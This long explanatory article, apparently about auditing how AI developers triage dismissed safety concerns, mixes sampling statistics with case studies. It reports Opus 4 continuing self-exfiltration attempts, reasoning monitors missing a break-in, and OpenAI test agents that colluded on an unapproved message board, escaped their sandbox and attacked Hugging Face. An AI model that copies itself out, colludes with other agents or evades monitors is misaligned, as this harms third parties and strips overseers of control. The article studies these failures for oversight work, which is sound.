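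It remains unclear whether the fix corrected the behavior Apollo had seen. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model and relied on similar scenarios in its own audits to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others it had deployed. An auditor should record that the company acted on the concern but did not repeat the original test.

Another finding in the same card fits the definition of a dismissed concern much better. When Opus 4 had apparently already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this very late, so the behavior was still largely present at release. The company tolerated the behavior because models generally avoided starting such attempts, and because it believed its security could stop a model of Opus 4's capability. The security argument, like the argument about process errors in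 2026, gets weaker as models become more capable.

### The red-team counts for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is unusual in giving triage numbers. ChatGPT agent can browse the web and use other tools on a user's behalf. Before its launch, 16 testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety tried to bypass its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. They made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and flagged another 69 that they considered safe but worth a review, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious.

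Of these 179 submissions, 16 (about 9%) exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either patched each of the 16 or decided after manual review that the content was allowed. It did not say how many fell into each group.

Even if all 16 were among the 110 submissions that specialist testers considered unsafe, the other 94 fell below the threshold. OpenAI may have been right about every one of them, since an answer can break the rules without giving anyone meaningful help with a weapon. OpenAI also used challenging prompts from the campaign to test the model's safety training. The release candidate responded safely 87.9% of the time, and other safeguards had to handle the rest.

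The card gives outsiders no way to check the 163 submissions below the threshold. Suppose all 16 above it were real problems. Triage would then have missed about 9% of the real problems if one in a hundred of the other submissions was also real, and about half if one in ten was.

Later testing of the product doesn't necessarily help. OpenAI says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation red-teamed ChatGPT agent after its release to look for new security vulnerabilities, but a flaw in the product's computer security wouldn't show whether OpenAI had judged the biological submissions correctly.

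The same card contains a more specific warning to track in later incidents. FAR.AI, another outside tester, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities that each got past some of the defenses. The safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which made that monitoring a potential single point of failure. OpenAI mentioned no fixes when describing these findings, though it said it had patched all seven of the broader attacks found by the UK AI Security Institute. FAR.AI also thought the product seemed more resistant than comparable models, which may have made the remaining weakness easier to accept.

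In 2026, Anthropic found a related weakness in its own monitors. Some new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An auditor shouldn't count this as an incident for ChatGPT agent, which is another company's product, but it would be a good reason for OpenAI to reopen FAR.AI's concern.

### What developers leave out

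Outsiders can count only the dismissals that developers choose to include in a card. As an unusual check on this, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked it to compare a near-final draft of the alignment section on Mythos 5 with what staff were saying. The model judged the draft fair, but wrote that it left out some problems staff had found and addressed during development, and gave limited detail in a few places because of competitive sensitivity. Anthropic thought the review was broadly reasonable but slightly more positive than the model's accompanying list of possible concerns seemed to justify. It published the review but not the list, which would have been far more useful to an auditor.

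This selection also makes it risky to compare developers. A company that discloses 100 tolerated problems will probably see more of them cause harm than a company that discloses 10. Ranking companies by the number that caused harm would penalize disclosure, and a company that disclosed nothing would get a perfect score. The share of incidents with an earlier trace favors disclosure instead, because a company that disclosed nothing would score zero. An auditor who compares companies should publish both measures, since they are biased in opposite directions.

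## Estimating the miss rate from a sample of dismissed concerns

An outsider can study only the dismissals that a developer publishes. Someone with access to the full concern log can draw a random sample of all dismissed concerns, investigate each one properly, and use the results to estimate how many real problems were dismissed. This is called an *elusion sample*, a term from legal document review.

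In a lawsuit, each side usually has to hand over its relevant documents. Companies hold too many emails for lawyers to read them all, so lawyers use keywords or software to choose which documents to read, and discard the rest. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the discards and count the relevant ones. Lawyers call the share that is relevant elusion, which is the same as the false omission rate. Hunton, a law firm, describes a case in which the two sides had agreed on keywords and the court ruled that an elusion test was a reasonable and proportional check on what the keywords missed.

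Lawyers need the test because searchers are poor judges of how much they have missed. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. They had found 20% on average. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so the results probably looked excellent to them.

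Studying the escalated concerns more closely can't replace sampling the dismissed ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this with a simple argument. Two developers could have identical files of escalated concerns even if every dismissed concern was a false alarm at one and real at the other. Any calculation that uses only the escalated files must give the same result for both developers, so it can't rule out that every dismissed concern was real.

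### Drawing the sample and checking it

The auditor first defines the set of concerns to sample from, such as every concern about one model that triage dismissed before the model's release. The list should include unanswered emails and unopened alerts, because a concern that is not listed cannot be sampled and the estimate will not cover it. The auditor also merges duplicate reports and removes any report of a problem that triage escalated through another report.

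The auditors then draw the sample with a random number generator, because the first 300 entries in the log might all come from the same few testers or the same early version of the model.

Next, investigators treat each sampled concern as though triage had escalated it. They need the right version of the model, enough attempts to reproduce the behavior, and someone who understands the alleged harm. Just rereading the original ticket is a much weaker check, because a reader who sees the same thin evidence will probably reach the same conclusion. Someone other than the person who dismissed the concern should recheck it.

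Grossman and Cormack also recommend that the review be blind. The auditor mixes in some items that the first reviewers accepted, shuffles everything and hides the earlier decisions. They cite research showing that reviewers' judgments shift when they know which group an item came from, or even when the order of the items reveals it. An audit of safety concerns would therefore include some escalated concerns in the sample and remove the triage notes from every item. Blinding won't make reviewers agree with each other.

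The auditor has to set the sample size and define what counts as a real problem before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to stop sampling after a run of good results. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that a company that uses one sample to improve its triage rules needs a fresh sample to show that the improved rules work.

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrospectively tested a system that estimated 123 lung cancer patients' risk of dying within two years and decided whom it could clear without human review. They used separate groups of patients to adjust the risk scores, set the threshold and count mistakes. In one version of the system, the adjustment cut the share of patients needing review from 100% to 43%, while the standard measure of overall reliability barely changed, from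 91.7% to 91.0%. The researchers had to look directly at whom the system cleared to find that the adjusted version would have cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die.

### What 300 rechecked concerns reveal

Recall the invented developer whose triage escalated 60 real problems and dismissed 900 concerns. An auditor rechecks 300 of the 900 and finds that 6 were real. Scaling up gives

$$\frac{6}{300} \times 900 = 18 \text{ missed problems}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{18}{60 + 18} \approx 23\%$$

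A different random 300 might have contained 3 real problems, or 10. The auditor therefore needs a range of plausible values, and the usual choice is the exact binomial interval. Its lower end is the false omission rate at which a sample of 300 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 6 or more real problems, which is about 0.7%. Its upper end is the rate at which the sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 6 or fewer, about 4.3%. For a pile of 900, that is roughly 7 to 39 missed problems:

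$$\frac{7}{60 + 7} \approx 10\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{39}{60 + 39} \approx 39\%$$

After 300 full investigations, the auditor still can't tell whether triage misses 10% or 40% of real problems. This range is disappointingly wide, but it is much better than no estimate. Even a 10% miss rate might surprise a company that had thought of its dismissals as 98% correct.

The binomial calculation is slightly too pessimistic here because it treats the pile as endless. The auditor has already checked a third of this pile, so only the other 600 concerns are uncertain. The *hypergeometric* distribution, which describes sampling from a finite pile without replacement, narrows the range to between 9 and 35 missed problems, or a miss rate of 13% to 37%. The correction matters only when the sample is a large share of the pile. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, an auditor checks 300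 of 70,000 discarded items and finds no missed items, and the correction lowers the maximum number of missed items from 856 to 853.

A sample with no real problems in it is easy to misread. Suppose the developer's auditor had rechecked 300 concerns and found that all 300 dismissals were right. If the false omission rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

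$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

Under the *rule of three*, if an event never occurs in $n$ random trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. If an auditor samples 300 of 900 dismissed concerns and finds no mistakes, up to 1% of the 900, or 9 concerns, could still be real problems. If triage caught 60 other problems, its miss rate could be as high as 9 in 69, or 13%. (Correcting for the sample being a third of the pile lowers these figures to 7 problems and about 10%.) The auditor can report finding no mistakes in the sample, but shouldn't conclude that triage made none.

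All these ranges assume that investigators recognize every real problem they recheck, and a bigger sample would not correct the error if they miss some. If they recognize only 80%, the estimate rises from 6 to 7.5 real problems in the sample and to about 23 in the pile, and the estimated miss rate rises from 23% to 27%.

### Why a low elusion rate can mislead

Legal reviewers have often used a sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and that this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". But if the true rate is 2%, a margin of 2 points covers everything from no missed documents to twice the true number. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), vendors and pundits have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately a sample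 can measure the share of relevant documents found.

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many real problems the sample contains. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) describes a test in which an expert read 1,000 documents drawn at random from a collection of 45,004 and found 73 relevant ones. Judged against the expert's decisions, the human review had caught 64% of relevant documents, with a range of 52% to 75%. That estimate is reasonably precise, but few safety audits will have 73 real problems in their sample.

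In July 2023, Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* ruled on an elusion test in a patent suit between Deal Genius and O2COOL. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents from the searches in question. It then sampled 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents it had discarded and found 2 more relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. By the time of the ruling, the discarded pile had grown to 662,502 documents. Favro calculated that even at this low rate, about 530 of them were relevant, roughly ten times as many as the searches had produced. Because the sample turned up only two relevant documents, the exact confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 70 to 2,000.

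O2COOL then proposed one more search term. It turned up 28 documents, all relevant, and none of them had been in the sample. This was to be expected, because a sample covering 0.4% of the pile had about an 89% chance of containing none of them. Favro thought the result raised questions about the reliability of the elusion test, but the test had worked properly and was just too small for what the parties wanted. Favro was surely right to order Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

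Grossman and Cormack write that elusion "conveys no useful information" by itself, since even a review that rejects every document can have a low elusion rate. An audit of dismissed concerns should therefore publish the elusion rate along with the number of concerns dismissed and the number of real problems escalated during triage.

### Sampling some dismissals more heavily

A simple random sample gives a trivial complaint about formatting the same chance of selection as an abandoned report about biological weapons. Most auditors would rather spend more time on the more serious reports, and *stratified sampling* lets them do this without distorting the estimate. The auditor divides the dismissed concerns into groups, samples each group at its own rate, and then weights each real problem found in the sample by one divided by its chance of selection.

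Suppose the developer's 900 dismissals include 50 that alleged severe harm and 150 others that someone closed in a hurry during the last week before launch. The auditor can still afford 300 investigations and divides them like this:

| Stratum | Dismissed | Rechecked | Found real | Weight | Estimated real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm alleged | 50 | 50 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Closed in a hurry | 150 | 75 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
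| Everything else | 700 | 175 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 900 | 300 | 9 | | 18 |

The weighted estimate is 18 real problems in the pile of dismissed concerns. Scaling up the 9 found in the sample of 300 without weights would give 27, which is too high because the auditor sampled most heavily where problems were most common.

The estimate is only slightly more precise than before. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary from one random sample to another, falls from about 6.0 problems to 5.5. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the routine stratum, where each problem found counts as four in the estimate. The main benefit is that the auditor now knows exactly how many of the severe concerns were real, assuming the investigations were sound. Skipping the routine stratum altogether would be a mistake, because the auditor would then learn nothing about 700 of the 900 dismissals.

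*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey of published research, provides a real example. The survey excluded 591 papers for 41 different reasons. Second readers then reread 122 of them, including at least two for each reason, and nobody reread a paper they had excluded themselves. After reweighting, the estimated share of wrong exclusions (the false omission rate) was 4.5%, with a range of 0.7% to 8.4%. That implied about 21 more eligible papers among the 469 that nobody had reread. The miss rate was only 1.4%, because most of the papers in the pool were eligible and the survey had kept nearly all of those. In the invented example, the miss rate is far higher than the false omission rate, so it isn't safe to infer one rate from the other.

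Grossman and Cormack suggest grouping items by how they were discarded. Their model protocol samples 400 documents that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that software excluded before anyone read them. A developer could separate the concerns that a person dismissed from the alerts that a filter suppressed. It would also learn whether the human review or the filter needs fixing.

The auditor should define the strata before the recheck, using information in the log. It is safer to group concerns by the harm that would follow if they were true than by their logged severity, because the person who dismissed a concern often rated its severity too, and that rating may be part of the mistake.

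### When only suspicious cases get a full investigation

Three hundred full investigations take a lot of staff time. Skimming all 300 concerns and investigating only the ones that look worrying would save time, but it would bring back the verification bias that made the cancer scan in the earlier example look far more accurate than it was.

Suppose the auditor skims 300 concerns, investigates the 40 that look worrying and finds 6 real problems. A reported miss rate of 6 out of 300 would assume that skimming overlooked no real problems among the other 260. The original reviewers may have made their mistakes by skimming too.

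The standard remedy is the *Begg-Greenes correction*, named after the two researchers who proposed it. It takes the rate of real problems among the fully checked members of each group and applies that rate to the unchecked members of the same group. Here the auditor could pick 52 of the 260 unworrying concerns at random and investigate them fully. If one turns out to be real, the correction gives

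$$\left(6 + 260 \times \frac{1}{52}\right) \times \frac{900}{300} = 33 \text{ missed problems}$$

and the estimated miss rate rises from 23% to 35%. In medicine, the effect can be just as large. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a breast cancer test, the correction reduced the share of cancers that the test appeared to catch from 97% to 86%.

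The correction assumes that, within each group, the fully checked cases are typical of the unchecked ones. This holds if the cases to check were chosen at random, but usually not if they come from a developer's existing records, because people reopen a dismissed concern for a reason. If a persistent tester pushed for the recheck, the reopened concerns are probably more serious than the rest, and the correction will overestimate the number of missed problems. If engineers reopened the concerns that were easy to reproduce, the correction may underestimate it, since subtle problems are hard to reproduce.

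The auditor can sometimes adjust for the reasons people reopened concerns, but only if the records show them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to cases where whether a patient got the full check depended on three screening tests instead of one. An auditor might similarly group concerns by severity, whether anyone reproduced them, and who reported them.

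Even with random selection, the result can depend on a single case. If the 52 extra investigations had found no real problems, the estimated miss rate would have been 23%, and if they had found two, it would have been 44%. Cronin and Vickers warn about this problem, citing a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported, after correction, that the test caught 100% of cases. The study had found no missed cases among the women it fully checked, and finding one would have cut the figure to 70%. A heart disease study with 32 missed cases gave a much steadier result, because changing that number to 25 or 40 moved the estimate by only about three percentage points.

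Research reviews have the same problem. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared ways of choosing papers to read in full. Four workflows rejected the same 209 records, so nobody retrieved those papers. A later run with an AI model selected 13 of the 209, and on a second look, 2 of those 13 had deserved a full read. The rejections had looked safe because four workflows agreed, but nobody knows how many of the other 196 were also wrong.

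### Comparing two independent reviews

Another method, *capture-recapture*, needs no random sample. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. An auditor can do something similar by having two teams independently search the whole dismissed pile.

Suppose that Team A finds 12 real problems and Team B finds 9, and that 6 appear on both lists. Team A found 6 of Team B's 9, which suggests that Team A finds about two thirds of the real problems. Its 12 should then be two thirds of the total:

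$$\frac{12 \times 9}{6} = 18$$

The two teams have found 15 different problems between them, so the estimate is that 3 more have escaped both.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to document review. The method estimates how many relevant documents reviewers have not yet found, so they can stop once they have probably found enough. In simulations, a cautious version that used the 95% confidence interval found about as many relevant documents as earlier methods, with less reading.

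The calculation assumes that the two teams miss problems independently. If the pile contained another 10 real problems that neither team had the expertise to recognize, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 18 when the true number was 28.

A milder undercount occurs whenever some problems are harder to spot than others. Suppose a pile contains 25 obvious problems and 25 subtle ones, and two teams each find 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. On average, each team finds 25 problems, and 17 are on both lists. The estimate is $25 \times 25 / 17 \approx 37$, although there are 50. It is too low because both teams find mostly obvious problems, which increases the overlap, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

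Two teams from the same company, with the same training and the same idea of a safety problem, will probably share many blind spots, and so will two runs of one AI model. An auditor should pair teams that are as different as possible, such as clinicians and security engineers, and still treat the result as a likely minimum. But if the clinicians read only the mental health reports and the engineers read only the security reports, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high, so both teams have to search the whole pile.

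Because of these problems, capture-recapture is a poor substitute for an elusion sample when the auditor can draw one. It is more useful for checking whether investigators miss real problems. If two teams recheck the same 300 sampled concerns and their lists of real problems barely overlap, neither list is complete.

### Problems too rare to sample

The misses that people worry about most are also the hardest to estimate, because they are rare. Suppose exactly one of the 900 dismissed concerns points to a potential catastrophe. A random sample of 300 has a one in three chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to recheck 855, so it would make more sense to recheck them all.

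Larger piles require more investigations. Ruling out five or more catastrophic cases among 100,000 dismissed alerts, with 95% confidence, would take about 45,000 investigations, even if none of them found such a case. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that cleverer sampling can't reduce this number by much. The number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of missed problems the auditor wants to rule out. This holds even if the auditor chooses each item based on earlier results, as long as the guarantee has to hold wherever in the pile the problems are.

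Grossman and Cormack compare this to polling Canadians about cancer diagnoses, which about 617 of them receive on a typical day. If a pollster asked 2,400 random Canadians whether they had received one that day, probably none would say yes, and the pollster could conclude only that fewer than 57,000 people nationwide had.

Giving severe problems more weight doesn't solve this. Suppose the auditor scores minor problems at 1 point, serious ones at 10 and catastrophic ones at 1,000. The sample of 300 contains five minor problems and one serious one, for 15 points, which scales up to 45 for the whole pile. If the pile also holds one catastrophic problem, the expected total is 1,045. The sample has a two in three chance of missing that problem, in which case the auditor reports 45. If the sample includes it, the auditor reports 3,045. The estimate is right on average, but any single audit is off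 by at least 1,000 points.

Severity weights are still useful for deciding where to look, and for comparing triage teams on moderately serious problems that occur often enough to count. They also stop a company from improving its score by catching more trivial problems while missing important ones. But the weights are a matter of judgment, and giving a catastrophe 100 points instead of 1,000 could easily reverse the ranking of two teams.

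For the rarest and worst problems, an auditor has to search deliberately. Grossman and Cormack recommend targeted searches of the discards when relevant items are scarce and reviewers can guess what they look like, an approach that worked well for O2COOL's extra search term. Anthropic also used a targeted search on its stored test runs. The auditor should not include problems found this way in the scaled-up estimate, because they were not chosen at random, but they do raise the known minimum. If the random sample contains 6 real problems and a targeted search finds 4 others, triage missed at least 10.

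If few enough dismissed concerns would be catastrophic if true, the auditor can recheck all of them, as with the 50 severe concerns in the stratified example. This removes the sampling error for concerns that someone recognized as potentially catastrophic, but not for those that looked harmless when they were raised. A reviewer who saw a single flattering reply from GPT-4o would have filed it with the 700 routine concerns, where it would have had a one in four chance of being rechecked.

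## Tracing an incident back to earlier warnings

A random sample will probably miss a rare catastrophe, but after an incident, an auditor knows what to look for. In a *trace-back*, the auditor searches the developer's records for earlier warnings of that incident.

The auditor first writes down what happened in the incident and when it began, then lists every earlier sign of the same problem, including those from monitoring tools, testers, outages and staff emails. For each sign, the auditor records who saw it, what they decided, what they knew at the time, and whether it reached someone with the power to act. From these records, the auditor can usually tell where a warning failed and whether acting on it would have made a difference.

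### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI models with ExploitGym, which measures how well they can find and exploit security holes. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models off the internet, and left off some of the safeguards in its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The AI agents taking the test got out of the sandbox and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

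*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes a review by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

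OpenAI was slow to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On July 19, an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's systems set off an investigation, and the investigators made the connection a day later.

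Whether an earlier observation counts as a warning depends on how the incident is defined. If the incident is the break-in at Hugging Face, it began on July 11, and anything OpenAI's staff noticed in May was a warning. If the incident is agents reaching the internet without permission, it began by May 26, and staff who noticed it that month had detected an incident in progress. The analysis below treats the break-in as the incident.

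The auditor also has to choose search terms. "Hugging Face" would be a poor one, because few people who saw the early signs could have known which company the agents would attack. It would probably also return a May 26 episode in which agents in a different research workload created a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July break-in. A better term is "Artifactory", the internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. The agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, so nearly all the early signs involve it.

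Some of the traces OpenAI found afterward don't belong on the list of warnings. On May 12, for example, an agent left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI doesn't indicate that anyone read the note at the time, so it doesn't count as a dismissed concern.

### Four warnings

People did notice at least four signs before the break-in.

| When | Who saw it | What they knew | What happened next | Did it reach someone able to act? | Type of failure |
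|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees | They thought monitoring of new models during tests was inadequate | Executives said tests had to move quickly | Yes, top executives | Dismissed |
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet | Not public | Apparently not | Never passed on |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the board and moving through the network | The run continued | Unclear | Dismissed |
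| July 5 | Incident responders | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on July 7 | Yes | Handled but misread |

The New York Times reported the earliest of these warnings in September 2026, in an article that Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees had emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no security measures as a result.

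OpenAI's reply appears in a Chinese account of the same article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company takes every safety report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also said the company recognized the need to move faster and had slowed some of its AI development, but the reported reply does not explain what happened to the two emails.

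Other insiders remember a healthier culture. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" until OpenAI fired the three of them in October 2026. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Both accounts could easily be true, since people who are free to object can still be overruled.

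OpenAI's later findings about its monitoring make the emails look prescient. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they weren't running on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

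Some warnings are too general to count as warnings of a particular incident. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that staff were raising concerns about the company's security practices before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The staff may well have been right, but an auditor who accepts warnings that broad will find one for almost any security incident at a large company.

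OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access". It hasn't said which team this was, how the team interpreted what it saw, or whether anyone outside the team heard about it. The label "never passed on" is an inference from OpenAI's statement that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the board. If the team told a manager who decided it was unimportant, the concern was dismissed rather than never passed on.

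News coverage tends to blur the difference between someone noticing a problem and the company knowing about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count late May among the chances OpenAI missed to spot the activity. Someone did spot it, but the people who later needed to know apparently never heard about it.

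This may have been the most valuable of the four warnings, because OpenAI was still training the research model. The agents that set up a new message board in July ran on a model that had trained while the old board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. If OpenAI had closed the route in May, the model might never have learned this behavior.

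On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders investigated and correctly determined that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so tracing the alert to the test seemed to explain it. The trace showed where the activity came from, but the test didn't call for the agents to organize themselves through OpenAI's own infrastructure.

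It's also unclear who decided to let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says on-call staff "determined" that it could, whereas OpenAI says they "advised" continuing. If they only gave advice, an auditor needs to find out who received it.

Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but eight days later the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of it. This was the second failure in handling the warning, and the auditor should record both, because fixing one wouldn't have fixed the other. An outsider could also miss the warning, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post that summarizes the technical report, doesn't mention the June 27 alert.

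**The July 5 compromise.** By July 4, the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter controls and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. As a side effect, the rebuild also wiped the message board.

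The tests resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight Universal Time on July 8, and by that afternoon they had a new board. OpenAI had closed one route but hadn't recognized that its agents were cooperating to find others. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told a conference that staff didn't realize the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

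In a letter to OpenAI, the US representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote that "evaluations were allowed to continue" after both the June 27 and July 5 alerts. That is fair for June 27, but it wrongly suggests that staff also ignored the July 5 alert, which they took seriously but misunderstood.

### What an outside auditor can't fill in

The list of four warnings could be incomplete. In another letter, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about this by June and took steps to cut off access. If they are right, this was a fifth warning, and at least some staff acted on it. Casar also asks about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, which OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied.

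The column for what people knew is the hardest to complete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. An outsider can see that the run continued after June 27, but not whether the responders knew that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory a day earlier. The advice looks reckless if they knew, but is much easier to defend if they had no way of knowing. METR and Redwood Research couldn't settle this either, because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior and not the company's response.

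An auditor inside the company could pull the on-call chat from June 27 and interview the responders. Collecting the messages first is best, because hindsight distorts memory.

The auditor also has to ask what acting on each warning would have achieved. If OpenAI had stopped the June 27 run, it would probably have discovered the compromise of Artifactory about a week earlier. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking tests that ran after July 7, so stopping one run in June would have prevented the break-in only if OpenAI had also learned enough to hold back or redesign the later runs. The Next Web claims in its headline that the earlier signals could have prevented the breach. OpenAI concedes only that they could have led to an earlier response, and the public evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

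### Different failures need different repairs

When a warning is never passed on, the developer needs a better way to get it to the right people. Telling on-call staff to stop tests more readily would not have helped with the late-May observation if they never heard about it. A shared log might have helped a great deal, because responders opening the July 5 incident could have searched it for "Artifactory" and found both the late-May observation and the June 27 alert. OpenAI now plans a protocol for triaging and escalating misbehavior, whether employees notice it or its monitors detect it.

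When staff see a warning and wrongly dismiss it, the developer has to change how staff make that decision. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible when agents can do a lot of damage overnight.

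But the rule depends on what people mean by "false positive". On June 27, responders traced the alert to an authorized test, and someone in a hurry could call that a false positive and let the run continue. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviors that require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents. Under that list, the June 27 alert would clearly be a true positive, whatever test the agents were taking.

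Neither repair would have been enough on July 5, when the right people knew about the compromise and had already shut the service down. Before restarting it, they asked how the agents got in and whether that route was closed, as a security team would after an ordinary attack. Someone also needed to ask why the agents had broken in and whether they would try another way. OpenAI plans to specify which teams must join the response to such incidents and who can approve a restart. That should help, as long as someone who studies model behavior has a say in the restart.

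The employees' emails are a harder case because they had already reached the company's top executives, who were weighing a warning about monitoring against a release date they presumably wanted to meet. A developer could have someone who isn't responsible for the launch make the final decision on such warnings, or at least require executives to enter their decisions in the concern log.

OpenAI has since fixed much of what the employees complained about. It now requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluations where the model uses tools. But these changes won't ensure that executives respond better to the next warning that could delay a launch.

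### Was the June 27 decision a bad one?

A trace-back finds misses, but it can't produce a miss rate or a false omission rate. It collects only the warnings that came before an incident, so it leaves out similar warnings that staff dismissed without any harm following, and it provides no denominator for either rate.

The June 27 dismissal was a false negative. The agents were communicating without permission and moving through the network, which would have been a problem even if they had never touched Hugging Face. Whether the responders made a bad decision is a separate question that depends on how often similar alerts turn out to be false alarms.

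Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose that stopping a run to investigate costs $50,000 in lost time, that a break-in at another company costs $10 million, and that stopping the run would prevent it. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above

$$\frac{50{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%$$

or 1 in 200. Now suppose that, over the past year, staff let runs continue after the following numbers of similar alerts:

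| What counts as a similar alert | Alerts where the run continued | Break-ins that followed | Share | Expected cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any network alert traced to a hacking test | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | $25,000 |
| Only those where agents were also using an unapproved channel | 20 | 1 | 5% | $500,000 |

Letting the run continue was a reasonable bet by the first count, though it turned out badly, but a serious mistake by the second, which puts its expected cost at ten times that of stopping. If stopping the run had only a one in five chance of preventing the break-in, the threshold for stopping would rise to 2.5%, and the two counts would still lead to opposite conclusions.

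An auditor should group alerts based only on what the responders knew when they decided. That favors the narrower count here, because the responders found the message board before giving their advice.

Even a perfect count of alerts would leave the true rate very uncertain, because there was only one break-in. With 1 break-in after 400 alerts, the 95% range for that rate runs from about 0.006% to 1.4%. With 1 after 20, it runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Both ranges include the 0.5% threshold. The estimates also tend to be too high, because nobody would have calculated them without a break-in.

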